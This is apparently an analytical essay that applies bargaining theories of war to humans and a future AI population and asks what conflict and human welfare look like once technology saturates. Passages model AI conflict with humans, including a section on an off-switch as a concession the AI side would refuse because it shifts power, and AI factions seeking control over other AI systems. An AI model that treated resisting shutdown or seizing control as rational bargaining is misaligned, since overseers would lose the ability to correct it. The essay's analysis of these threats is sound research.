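Another sign of acceleration is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, so a loss of 0.7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 50% (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about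 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This is unusual because loss normally falls as a power law in computing, data and model size, so each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of computing than the last (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*).

There are less exciting explanations for the jump. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test text was small and that a change in how models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. METR has since reported that two broader capability indices show no such break, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s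 perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The catch-up explanation seems plausible to me for part of the jump,

 though it would not account for the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic.

### Why speed doesn't reveal the ceiling

Faster progress shortens every estimate of the time left. If the pace doubled to two orders of magnitude a year, Forethought's estimate of 6 to 16 years would fall to 3 to 8, but the number of orders of magnitude left would be just as uncertain.

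Growth far below a ceiling looks much the same wherever the ceiling is. On a logistic curve, the usual S-shaped model of growth towards a limit, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A capability at a millionth of its ceiling grows only 0.0001% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, and at a trillionth the difference is a million times smaller. No test of today's AI could distinguish these cases. The lack of strong diminishing returns at Anthropic is some evidence that the limit isn't close, but it doesn't show whether six or sixteen orders of magnitude of growth remain.

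A measure can also reach its limit while the capability behind it keeps growing. Loss can't fall below zero, and a loss of 0.7 falling by 0.156 a year would reach zero in four and a half years. The real floor must be higher, since nobody can predict every line that a programmer will write. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. A model at the floor would predict that text as well as possible, but it could still improve in other ways. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems.

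The date also depends on policy. Pachocki proposes limits that developers would agree not to cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that companies could keep discovering better algorithms while the limits were in place. If the companies later abandoned the limits, they could catch up very quickly. A ten-year pause in training might therefore postpone saturation by much less than ten years.

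### Knowledge, industry and settlement

Maturity in Bostrom's sense is mainly about knowledge. A civilization's power also depends on what it has built and how far it has spread, and these develop on different timescales.

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. The Sun's output is about 2 × 10^13 times as much, or 44 doublings more. If industry doubled every year, it could use all of that output in 44 years, while at 2% annual growth it would need about 1,500. Most of the expansion would have to happen away from Earth, because after 13 doublings on the ground, industry would give off as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun. No one knows whether factories could keep doubling every year while taking apart asteroids, so 44 years is optimistic.

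Space settlement could start early. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's output would be enough to send small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to galaxies beyond it. Finishing would take far longer, because the far edge of the Milky Way is roughly 75,000 light-years away and the most distant galaxies that probes could reach are billions of light-years away.

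| Clock | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: 6 to 16 orders of AI software progress | under 3 years (*r* = 1.2) | 16,000 years (*r* = 0.8, fixed chips) |
| Industry: use of the Sun's whole output | 44 years (yearly doubling) | 1,500 years (2% growth) |
| Settlement: reaching the far edge of the galaxy | 75,000 years (near light speed) | 7.5 million years (1% of light speed) |

The clocks aren't independent. In the slow case for knowledge, industrial growth would shorten the wait by supplying more chips. Some discoveries may also need equipment that only a much larger industry could build, and then knowledge could not be complete until industry was well advanced. The table covers only AI software, so discoveries in security or persuasion might continue after all three clocks had run out.

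"Maturity" may therefore have no single date, so a promise that an arrangement will be safe after maturity is unclear unless we know whether it refers to the end of invention or the end of industrial growth. An arrangement vulnerable mainly to new weapons needs to last until weapons research stops producing them. One vulnerable to a rival with more factories needs to last until the factories stop multiplying, which may be centuries after the last important invention.

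### Surviving the interval

An arrangement's chance of surviving depends heavily on the length of the interval. With a 1% chance of ending each year, an arrangement has a 64% chance of surviving the 44 years of fast industrial growth, but only about one chance in 3.5 million of surviving the 1,500 years of slow growth. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chances are 96% over 44 years and 22% over 1,500. To have a 90% chance of lasting until probes reach the far edge of the galaxy, an arrangement would need a yearly risk of no more than about 1.4 in a million.

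On these figures, fast progress seems safer because it leaves fewer years in which something can go wrong, but some risks come with each step in technology rather than each year. If every order of magnitude brings a 5% chance of upsetting the arrangement, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten orders, whether they take 10 years or 100. Adding a further risk of 0.5% a year reduces that chance to 57% over 10 years and 36% over 100. Speed still helps, but the advantage could disappear if haste makes each step more dangerous. At one order a year, the parties would have about twelve months to notice that a new capability had weakened their treaty and agree on a repair, compared with a decade if each order took ten years.

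An arrangement that isn't secure for the whole interval at the start can still survive if the parties can strengthen it after each stage, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". Anyone judging an arrangement should therefore look at how its terms would work while industry is growing, and especially at whether they promise fixed amounts or shares. If humans kept 10 of today's 20 terawatts and never expanded, their share would fall from half to about 0.05% after ten doublings of the total, without anyone breaking the agreement. A guaranteed share of all new capacity would prevent this, but someone would have to measure that capacity and enforce the share while capacity doubled every year.

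## Which causes of conflict remain when relative power is fixed

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so parties who could foresee how a war would end ought to agree on that result beforehand and avoid the damage. The political scientist James Fearon considers their failure to do so the central puzzle about war (*Rationalist Explanations for War*, 1995).

Suppose two parties dispute $100. Either can start a fight that costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that leaves each more than $30.

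Fearon argues that rational parties fight when something stops them from finding such a split or keeping to it. They may hide their strength or willingness to fight, and have reason to lie about both. Or they may see a good split but be unable to trust each other to honour it, which is a *commitment problem*. Fearon allows that some prizes can't be divided, but doubts this explains many wars, since parties can usually add money or other concessions to a deal. He sets aside leaders who misjudge the odds and leaders who leave others to bear the harm of their wars, though he thinks both matter in practice.

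### How a shift in power breaks a bargain

The stabilizing argument depends on one kind of commitment problem, in which one side is growing stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power must be to make agreement impossible. He wrote about states, but his analysis can also be applied to humans and an AI population.

Suppose humans and the AI side share benefits worth 1 a year, and both value a benefit next year at δ times the same benefit now, where δ is slightly below 1. All benefits from this year on are then worth *B* = 1/(1 − δ). Let *H*₁ and *A*₁ be what humans and the AI side could each expect to get by fighting this year, and *A*₂ what the AI side could expect to get by fighting next year, when it will be stronger.

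1. To keep humans from attacking now, the AI side must offer them at least *H*₁.
2. The most it can hand over this year is everything, which is worth 1.
3. From next year it can get *A*₂ by fighting, so nobody will believe a promise to accept less. Humans can therefore count on at most *B* − *A*₂ from then on, which is worth δ(*B* − *A*₂) today.
4. The best believable offer is 1 + δ(*B* − *A*₂). Since 1 + δ*B* = *B*, this equals *B* − δ*A*₂.
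5. Humans do better by attacking if *H*₁ > *B* − δ*A*₂. Rearranging and subtracting *A*₁ from both sides gives Powell's condition:

δ*A*₂ − *A*₁ > *B* − (*A*₁ + *H*₁)

The left side is how much the AI side's power grows in one year. The right side is the *bargaining surplus*, which is what the parties gain together by agreeing instead of fighting. Bargaining fails when that growth is larger than the surplus.

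Suppose that fighting destroys a share *d* of all present and future benefits, and that the winner takes the rest. If the AI side's chance of winning is about to rise by *D*, and both sides are very patient, the condition becomes *D*(1 − *d*) > *d*. When fighting destroys 20% of the benefits, *D* has to exceed 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points.

At even odds, humans who fight now can expect half of the remaining 80%, or 40% of the prize. Once the AI side's chance of winning reaches 75%, it can insist on 75% of 80%, or 60%, which leaves humans with the same 40%. If humans expect that chance to rise above 75%, they do better to attack at once. As Fearon points out, a declining party in this position fears the peace it would have to accept, even though it has no reason to fear a later attack.

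The 25-point threshold depends on the assumption that war does permanent damage. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) uses a model in which each side suffers a one-off loss instead. If that loss equals five years' worth of the whole prize, a rise of about 11 points from even odds is enough to rule out lasting peace when the parties discount the future by 1% a year, and a rise of about one point is enough when they discount it by 0.1%. Parties that expect to live for a very long time could therefore be quicker to fight over a shift in power, because a one-off loss matters less to them.

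A slow shift isn't necessarily safe either. In the version with permanent damage, parties that discount by 0.1% a year would fight over a rise of 26 points even if it took ten years, because nothing the AI side could offer in the meantime would make up for what came after.

### Setting the shift to zero

If power is fixed, *A*₂ equals *A*₁, and the left side of Powell's condition becomes −(1 − δ)*A*₁, which is never positive. The right side is positive whenever fighting destroys anything. The condition therefore cannot hold, however patient the parties are and whether the losses from war are permanent or one-off.

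This is the strongest formal support for the stabilizing argument, and it shows what a lasting settlement could look like. If each side has an even chance of winning and fighting would destroy 20% of what is at stake, both sides do better with any division that gives each between 40% and 60% than they would by fighting. These figures do not change over time, so neither side gains by waiting for a better moment to attack.

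Fixed power would also end peaceful renegotiation. If the AI side's chance of winning a war rose from 50% to 60%, no war would follow, but the smallest share it would accept would rise from 40% to 48%, so an arrangement that gave it 45% would have to change. Power shifts far too small to cause a war can keep changing the terms for as long as the shifts continue.

The parties also have to believe that power will stay fixed. If humans suspect that one more discovery would give the AI side a decisive advantage, they have the same motive to attack as if they knew it would. It can be hard to tell whether capability has stopped growing for good or only paused.

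Powell's calculation assumes that each side knows the other's strength, that neither gains by striking first, and that a settlement leaves their strength unchanged. It also assumes that weapons cost nothing to maintain and that each party acts as a single decision-maker. Technological maturity alone would not make any of these assumptions true.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

If both parties in the $100 dispute feel certain of winning, each values a fight at $80 and no split can satisfy them both. Fearon argues that two rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so such disagreements must come from something one side knows and the other doesn't. Simply sharing this information doesn't help, because if a claim to be strong or determined won better terms, weak parties would make it too, and nobody would believe it.

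In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders had expected Russia to bluster. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the Russian estimate by explaining how it planned to win, since that might have spoiled the plan.

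Baliga and Sjöström distinguish between two kinds of secret. If the parties know each other's strength and hide only how much they would mind a war, a mediator can propose a split in proportion to strength, and both will accept it. Hidden strength is harder to deal with. Suppose humans think the AI side's chance of winning is either 30% or 80%, with equal probability, and the two sides' combined losses from a war would equal 20% of the prize. Baliga and Sjöström's formula then gives at least a one-in-six chance of war, whatever bargaining procedure the parties use. A strong AI side will insist on a large share. If it could get that share without risking war, a weak AI side would demand the same, and humans would rather fight than concede it to both.

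Verification can remove this cause even if it is imperfect. In the example, a peaceful settlement becomes possible once inspectors narrow the gap between the two estimates from 50 points to 40. Better prediction helps if it relies on evidence that the other side can't fake. But some facts lose their military value once an enemy learns them, so a party may refuse inspection even when it has nothing to gain from bluffing. A long peace could make the problem worse, because the two sides would have no battles to learn from.

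Better information doesn't always prevent a war. Powell argues that Britain fought Germany in 1939 after becoming more certain about Hitler's aims. Britain had concluded that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him.

### First-strike advantages

A *first-strike advantage* is the increase in a party's chance of winning that comes from attacking first. Suppose attacking first adds *f* to the attacker's chance and takes *f* from the defender's. Under Powell's condition, bargaining then fails when 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. If fighting destroys 20% of the prize, bargaining between equals fails once the advantage exceeds 12.5 percentage points. At exactly 12.5 points, an attacker has a 62.5% chance of winning the remaining 80%, which is worth half the original prize on average. Each side therefore needs at least half to hold back. If the advantage is any larger, each side needs more than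 half, so no division can satisfy both.

Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another shift in power. A party that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first, so the balance of power moves against it during the talks. This shift will occur even if technology is fixed.

Even a smaller first-strike advantage reduces the room for agreement. If striking first adds 5 points, the range of acceptable shares narrows from 40–60% to 44–56%. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages usually matter because they make other disputes harder to settle. European leaders had extreme ideas about the value of attacking first in 1914, but they had previously been at peace with the same weapons. He also explains why the prospect of future dealings may not restrain anyone. Two gunslingers might both prefer to live in peace, but a man who has been shot in the back can't punish the other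 by refusing to cooperate next time.

Fear can make the problem spread. Baliga and Sjöström describe parties who would each rather have peace but can't rule out that the other is determined to attack. The ones who would lose least from a war strike first to be safe. This gives slightly more cautious parties a reason to strike too, and in some cases all of them attack.

If striking first gives an advantage, both parties could know the exact odds and still want to attack first, so accurate prediction wouldn't solve the problem. Monitoring helps if a warning comes early enough to blunt the attack, though a false alarm could start a war. Physical protection is more dependable, whether from forces that can survive a surprise attack or perhaps from the distances between star systems, if those favour defence.

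### Concessions that carry power

Parties sometimes bargain over things that are themselves sources of strength. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded several small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Both governments had wanted to avoid the war that followed.

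In later work that Powell discusses, Fearon found that concessions of this sort need not lead to war if each small one changes the balance only slightly. One side can keep conceding a little more without either side ever gaining by fighting. In an example that Baliga and Sjöström work through, the shares gradually approach a fixed limit, so the arrangement drifts for a long time without war or new technology.

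The danger comes from concessions that can't be made in small steps, such as giving up a mountain pass. Powell finds that when the side asked to concede has the bargaining power, war between patient parties is certain only if the concession raises the dissatisfied side's chance of winning by at least *d*/(1 − *d*). That is again 25 percentage points when fighting destroys 20%. If the dissatisfied side has the bargaining power, an increase of any size can be enough.

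Prediction and monitoring don't remove this cause. The Finns refused because they could see what the concession might lead to. Splitting a concession into smaller pieces or offering compensation in kind may help. In European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals to gain as well, which Fearon interprets as a way to reduce the motive for preventive war.

### The cost of armed peace

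Powell also considers the cost of keeping the peace by deterrence. If each side must spend heavily on weapons every year, one of them may prefer to fight once and, if it wins, stop paying. In 1953, President Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but wrote that if the expense continued indefinitely it "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

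If both sides are very patient, at least one prefers war when the share of all resources that fighting would destroy is smaller than the sum of two amounts: the share the two sides together spend on their militaries, and the disadvantage of letting the rival choose when to rearm and attack. Suppose each side spends 6% of all resources on weapons, war would destroy 20%, and whichever side rearms for an attack can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 55%. A side's chance of winning is then 10 percentage points higher if it attacks than if it is attacked (55% rather than 45%), which is worth 8% of all resources because only 80% would survive the war. Adding the 12% spent on weapons gives 20%, the same share that war would destroy, so any further expense would make at least one side prefer war.

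This calculation doesn't depend on power shifting. Maturity could raise or lower the resources needed for deterrence, depending on whether the final technology favours defenders. Verification can help a great deal because parties that can check each other's arsenals can keep smaller ones, although inspections also take resources. Better prediction of who would win does not reduce the resources needed.

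### Factions within a party

A war can be bad for a party as a whole but good for the faction that governs it. In the example with even odds, the other side would give up at most 60% of the prize to avoid a war. Suppose the governing faction has only a 50% chance of staying in office if it accepts that offer, and gets nothing if it loses office. Its expected share is then 30% of the prize. War would give its side 40% on average, so the faction does better by fighting if victory would raise its chance of keeping office above 75%.

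Powell traces this to a commitment problem inside the party. Both factions would gain if the one out of power could promise the other a good enough share after a peaceful settlement, but nobody can enforce the promise. Inspectors from the other side can't fix this, because everyone may already know what the faction wants. Protecting whoever loses office would help. If the faction out of power always received at least 20% of its side's resources, the governing faction would gain from war only if victory raised its chance of keeping office to about 92% or more.

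Either side could cause an arrangement between humans and AI to break down in this way. A human government might expect a war to keep it in office, and one group of AI systems might expect a conflict with humans to give it control over the other AI systems.

### Goals that no division satisfies

Humans and AI systems might disagree about something that can't be shared, such as who has the final say over the Earth. Fighting may seem unavoidable, since every outcome gives one side everything and the other nothing.

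Powell disagrees. War over an indivisible prize works like a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so both sides would do better with a peaceful lottery that has the same odds and destroys nothing. In the example, a coin toss would give each side a 50% chance of the whole prize, while fighting gives each the equivalent of a 40% chance. But the loser may refuse to accept the result, so Powell classes indivisible stakes as a commitment problem.

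The loser of the toss would be strongly tempted to refuse the result, because accepting it leaves the loser with nothing, while fighting would still bring an expected 40%. Disarming the loser would prevent this, but then the toss would transfer power as well as the prize, and a party might never agree to it. Repeating the toss every year works better if holding the prize for a year gives no military advantage. This year's loser can still expect half of everything from next year on, which is better than fighting as long as it values next year at more than 80% of this one. Fearon suggests alternation for similar reasons, though he admits that in the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, probably no one thought of having two princes take turns as king.

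If two sides settle a dispute by lottery, monitoring can show whether the draw was fair but can't make the loser comply. Baliga and Sjöström note that pride or ideology can rule out even a fair lottery. If a party would rather be destroyed than give up its claim without a fight, peace offers the two sides no joint gain, and more information doesn't change that.

### Settling by a simulated contest

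Very capable parties might be able to settle a dispute by simulating a war instead of fighting it. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on preventing conflict between advanced AI systems, gives the example of two countries that both trust a war simulator. They run it once and award the disputed territory to the simulated winner. Each has the same chance of winning as in a real war, without the losses of fighting. If the territory can be divided, they could instead use the simulator's odds to set each side's share.

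For this to work, the parties must first agree on how troops, weapons and plans translate into a chance of victory. If they disagree, they have to bargain over the simulator before bargaining over the territory, and Clifton warns that this could go on without end. They could leave the estimate to a third party, but both would have to trust that party.

The parties must also supply true information about their own strength. A party that can deceive the simulator has as much reason to bluff as one that can deceive an enemy. An inspector who saw everything but published only the odds would partly overcome the reluctance to reveal secrets. Baliga and Sjöström describe a similar role for mediators, who can hide what each side has told them so that neither learns it is a good moment to attack. Clifton adds that each side's cost of war may also be secret. That should matter less, since a split in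 proportion to known strength is acceptable to both sides whatever their costs.

Even if both sides know the exact odds of winning, the loser still has to comply with the outcome, just as it would after a coin toss. An outside force might compel it to comply, possibly AI systems built to enforce the treaty.

One side may also try to avoid the procedure altogether. Clifton describes "commitment races", in which each party hurries to bind itself to a demand before the other does, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. If both drivers do this, they crash. If the parties can observe each other, they may spot a dangerous commitment in time to stop it, but a commitment is also more useful when the other side is sure to see it. More intelligence might lead both parties to adopt a careful procedure, or it might just help them bind themselves faster.

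### Humans and AI

Goldstein argues that both information failures and commitment problems would be unusually likely between humans and AI systems. Human states can judge one another by past wars and familiar weapons, but nobody has fought an AI population, and a score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of its chance of winning. Biological weapons might not affect it. Its developers can't simply read its plans from its internal workings, and it may behave unexpectedly in situations unlike those they tested it in.

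Such difficulties make the odds uncertain, but uncertainty can cause a war only if the two sides disagree about the odds. Goldstein expects this, because they may weigh evidence in very different ways and because people who see AI systems as tools may assume that humans are bound to win. Bluffing would then work better than it does between states that know each other well.

Goldstein's case for commitment problems rests mainly on the growth of AI capabilities. More data and computing make AI systems more capable, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI systems may begin to improve themselves. Humans therefore can't rely on an AI population to keep a bargain that it will soon be strong enough to break. This part of the argument fits Powell's condition closely, and it would no longer hold if relative power stopped shifting.

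| Cause that Goldstein describes | Does it depend on growth? | Once relative power is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability rising quickly or in jumps | Yes | Disappears |
| Dispute over whether AI systems may improve themselves | Yes | Disappears once no improvement would add power |
| Unfamiliar weapons and abilities | Partly | Fades with study, though untested in war |
| Opaque AI reasoning and different ways of weighing evidence | No | Remains unless inspection improves |
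| Bluffing | No | Remains |
| Dispute over an off-switch | No | Remains |
| No shared limits on how to fight | No | Remains unless the parties create some |

The off-switch is a concession that would itself shift power to humans. If humans could shut down every AI system, the AI side's chance of winning a conflict might fall from 50% to almost nothing, a drop far larger than the 25-point threshold. Introducing the switch a few data centres at a time might make it easier to accept, but each stage would still weaken the AI side, which could expect worse terms as the switch covered more.

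The last row of the table concerns how far a war would go more than whether it would start. Human enemies have often limited their wars by respecting obvious lines, such as a river, a border, or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein, following the economist Thomas Schelling, calls these *focal points* and argues that many of them work because both sides have something similar to lose. But an AI population may have no civilians or cities, and its data centres may be in human cities. In his payoffs, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, restraint is worthwhile for a side only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to show restraint too.

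Several of his remedies would still be useful at maturity. Better tests of AI capability and better methods for interpreting AI systems would reduce disagreement about each side's odds in a conflict. Giving AI systems territory, perhaps Antarctica, would create a border that both sides could recognize. The two sides could also publish "price lists" that matched each human city with a particular group of computers. His proposal to cap the growth of AI capability would no longer be needed, because capability would already have stopped growing.

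Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He compares a much larger gap to humans stepping on ant-hills, where the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting and has little reason to bargain. Fixing relative power with such a gap could still produce a stable peace, but on very poor terms for humans. If humans had a 1% chance of winning, and fighting would destroy 1% of the prize, both sides would accept any split that gave humans between about 1% and 2% of it.

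## Whether the gap between humans and AI freezes, widens or closes

How good or bad a lasting peace would be for humans depends on how large the gap between them and AI is when relative power stops shifting. Some people expect the gap to freeze at technological maturity and others expect it to widen or close, often because they are thinking of different gaps.

| Gap | What it compares | What could still change it after technology saturates |
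|---|---|---|
| Individual ability | One person with one AI system | Redesigned brains, larger machines |
| Total computing | All human brains with all AI hardware | Building more hardware |
| Share of resources | The land, energy and machines each side controls | Growth, trade, taxes, seizure |
| Bargaining position | What each side would have if cooperation ended | AI needing humans less, or either side becoming able to do more harm |

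These gaps can move in different directions. Humans could be worse than machines at every task and still own all the machines. Even with a billionth of the world's computing power, they could have a strong bargaining position if they held a working off-switch.

### Two ceilings, far apart

The gap in individual ability would freeze if brains and machines each reached a ceiling and stayed there. For brains, the ceiling seems to be close. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) modelled what would happen if the primate brain kept growing on its present plan. The main problem is wiring. If every unit in a brain had a link to every other, 1,000 units would need 999,000 links, and 2,000 units would need about four million. Real brains limit this by connecting mostly nearby units, but as a brain grows, wiring still takes up more of its volume and signals take longer to cross it.

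In Hofman's model, the human brain's processing power peaks at a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present size. Modern humans already have about two-thirds of that maximum power. Another model he discusses puts the human brain 20–30% below its optimum. On either estimate, a brain of the present design could be at most about 50% more powerful than today's, though Hofman can't rule out that new structures might evolve.

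Machines have much more room to improve than people do. Forethought roughly estimates that AI software alone could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude. A freeze would leave a huge difference between one person and one AI system, assuming nobody redesigns the human brain. This comparison doesn't account for the number of AI systems.

### More hardware with the same technology

Total computing can keep growing after technology stops improving. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work. In the model, the computing needed to replace a worker falls to a fixed minimum, while the stock of computing keeps growing.

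In this economy a person's work is worth, at most, the computing it saves. If replacing a translator takes 10^17 operations per second, the translator can earn no more than the rent on that much computing. Labour's share of all income can then be no larger than

*H* / (*Q* + *H*),

where *H* is the computing it would take to replace all human workers and *Q* is the computing that machines provide. Suppose there are eight billion workers, each of whom takes 10^18 operations per second to replace, which is the top of Restrepo's range for a human brain. *H* is then 8 × 10^27. If machines provide the same amount, labour earns at most half of all income. If they provide a thousand times as much, labour earns at most 0.1%.

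The Sun's total output could power about 10^46 operations per second if each operation erases ten bits at Landauer's limit. Labour's share would then be less than one part in 10^18. Restrepo also cites a long-run estimate of 10^54 operations per second, which would require tens of millions of stars like the Sun on the same assumptions.

In this model, wages level off while everything else grows. Total wages never drop below what they were before AI because, Restrepo argues, workers could always withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument is weaker if land and energy are scarce, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that people own these resources and would collect the income.

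That reply, like the whole model, takes property rights for granted. Restrepo shows that nearly all income would go to the owners of computers, but the owners could be humans. The gap in resources widens only if the AI side, or a few people, end up owning the hardware.

### Enhancing people, or copying them

Humans might instead try to catch up in ability. Enlarging the brain would help little, according to Hofman's figures. Connecting it to machines may not help much either, according to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). That paper builds on a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people make task-relevant choices at about 10 bits per second, whether typing, moving or remembering. The senses take in around 10^9 bits per second, according to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, which also notes that the claim about slow thinking is controversial. If the delay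 comes from forming the next decision, a faster connection won't remove it.

Running a copy of a person's brain on a computer would avoid the limits that the skull and nerves place on a human mind. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which reproduces only the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

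Emulating a brain requires recording its activity, mapping its structure and running a model of it. All three have advanced since 2008. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500, for the first worm brain, to roughly $100 in recent work on fish larvae. But no method can yet record every spike of every neuron in any animal's brain. Models also mostly leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

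Emulating even a fly remains out of reach. In September 2026 a group including HHMI Janelia and Google released a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) present in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*. People soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations with public code did not run the whole loop from sensation to movement. The map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells.

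The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) predicts that AI will match humans first, and that even with its help emulation would take another year or more. Some of the work is physical and hard to speed up. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and the scan destroys the brain, so a team that collected the wrong information could not scan it again. Nobody knows the rules by which connections between neurons change over hours and days, either. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might start out as the original person and then gradually change, much as a person can under long-term medication.

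By the same essay's estimate, running one emulation at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, so the world's present AI computing could run only about 500 to 2,000 emulations. That limit would rise with time. If each emulation needs 10^18 operations per second, the Sun could power about 10^28 of them.

Emulation would close part of the gap in ability, because an emulated person could run faster than a biological one and work alongside thousands of copies. But the emulated mind would still have a design that evolved for a body on the savannah, and an AI designed for a task would probably need far less computing power to do it. An emulated person could adopt better designs piece by piece, but might become less and less like the human who was scanned.

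### Owning AI instead of competing with it

At technological maturity, biological human labour could hardly compete with machines, since some machine would be better or cheaper at almost any job. Human values might still compete, because people can decide what work is for without doing it, just as a vineyard's owner can choose what to grow without pruning the vines. If humans own AI systems that gather and defend resources for them, the gap in resources can disappear even while the gap in ability remains enormous.

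This version of the closing case assumes that the AI systems pursue their owners' goals and that the owners' claims remain in force. It also assumes that human goals don't slow an AI down when it competes with AI systems that have simpler goals. The systems would need to understand what their owners value, because nobody could direct them order by order. At 10 bits per second, all the choices a person makes in 80 years of waking life come to about two gigabytes.

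The gap between humans and AI could also close for some people and not for others. Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool, everyone else has to bargain with the people who control it, and the outcome depends on how much those people care about the rest. In one of his examples, 5% of the population controls the chips and supplies that AI depends on. This group stays at least as well off as before AI, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all, until the AI can produce 92% of its output without humans. The other 95% need the AI to care about them a good deal once it can produce half its output without humans. The groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict.

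Controlling something that AI needs helps people only if AI can't get it elsewhere. If several groups of people can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until none gains from the deal. Restrepo suggests spreading the gains through a universal income or by treating computing as a public resource, like land.

### What a bargain would leave humans

Mohseni's model shows how these gaps affect human welfare. The share of resources that humans get depends on five things:

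- *Capability*, κ, is how much output the AI gets, by the standard of its own goals, from each unit of resources.
- *Independence*, θ, is the fraction of that output it could produce without humans.
- The *cost of conflict* is what each side would lose if bargaining failed. For humans it is a fraction of their welfare before AI, and for the AI it is a fraction, γ, of its potential output.
- *Bargaining power* covers the AI's other advantages, such as patience and speed.
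- *Alignment*, α, is the weight from 0 to 1 that the AI gives to human welfare. Its own output gets the rest.

The two sides choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains from agreeing, weighted by bargaining power. This guarantees only that neither side does worse than it would if talks failed. Failed talks could leave humans much worse off than they were before AI.

Mohseni sets human welfare at 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is the human share of resources and *s* is how productive resources are when humans hold them. Before AI, humans have all the resources and *s* is 1, so their welfare is about 0.63. If AI raises *s* to 10, humans reach the same welfare with a tenth of the resources.

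By Proposition 1, an AI that cares nothing for humans gives them no more than their help is worth, so they can get their tenth only while its independence is below 90%. Humans can make up for lost usefulness with the ability to do damage, but a fully independent AI leaves them more than a tenth only if they could destroy more than a tenth of its potential output. Mohseni does not count this as mutually beneficial, since the AI would do better without humans.

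Proposition 2 shows that humans can end up worse off than before AI even if the AI needs their work. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives humans just enough to keep them working, or just enough to match what they would have without a deal, whichever is more. Suppose 5% of resources keeps the human workforce going and a conflict would leave humans with half of their pre-AI welfare. Humans then end up with 62% of that welfare, even if the AI can produce nothing without them. Competition between AI systems for human partners could raise the human share, but never above what human help is worth.

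### How much the AI has to care

**Proposition 3** gives the alignment that humans need once the AI is fully independent and has nothing to fear from them. Leaving them a tenth of the resources costs the AI κ/10 in output and gives them welfare of 0.63. The AI gains from doing so only if

α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × κ/10.

Solving for α gives a lower bound that holds under any bargaining procedure. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it needs to care somewhat more about humans, because it stops giving once it values keeping the next bit of resources more than humans having it.

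| Capability | Lower bound on required alignment | Required alignment if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

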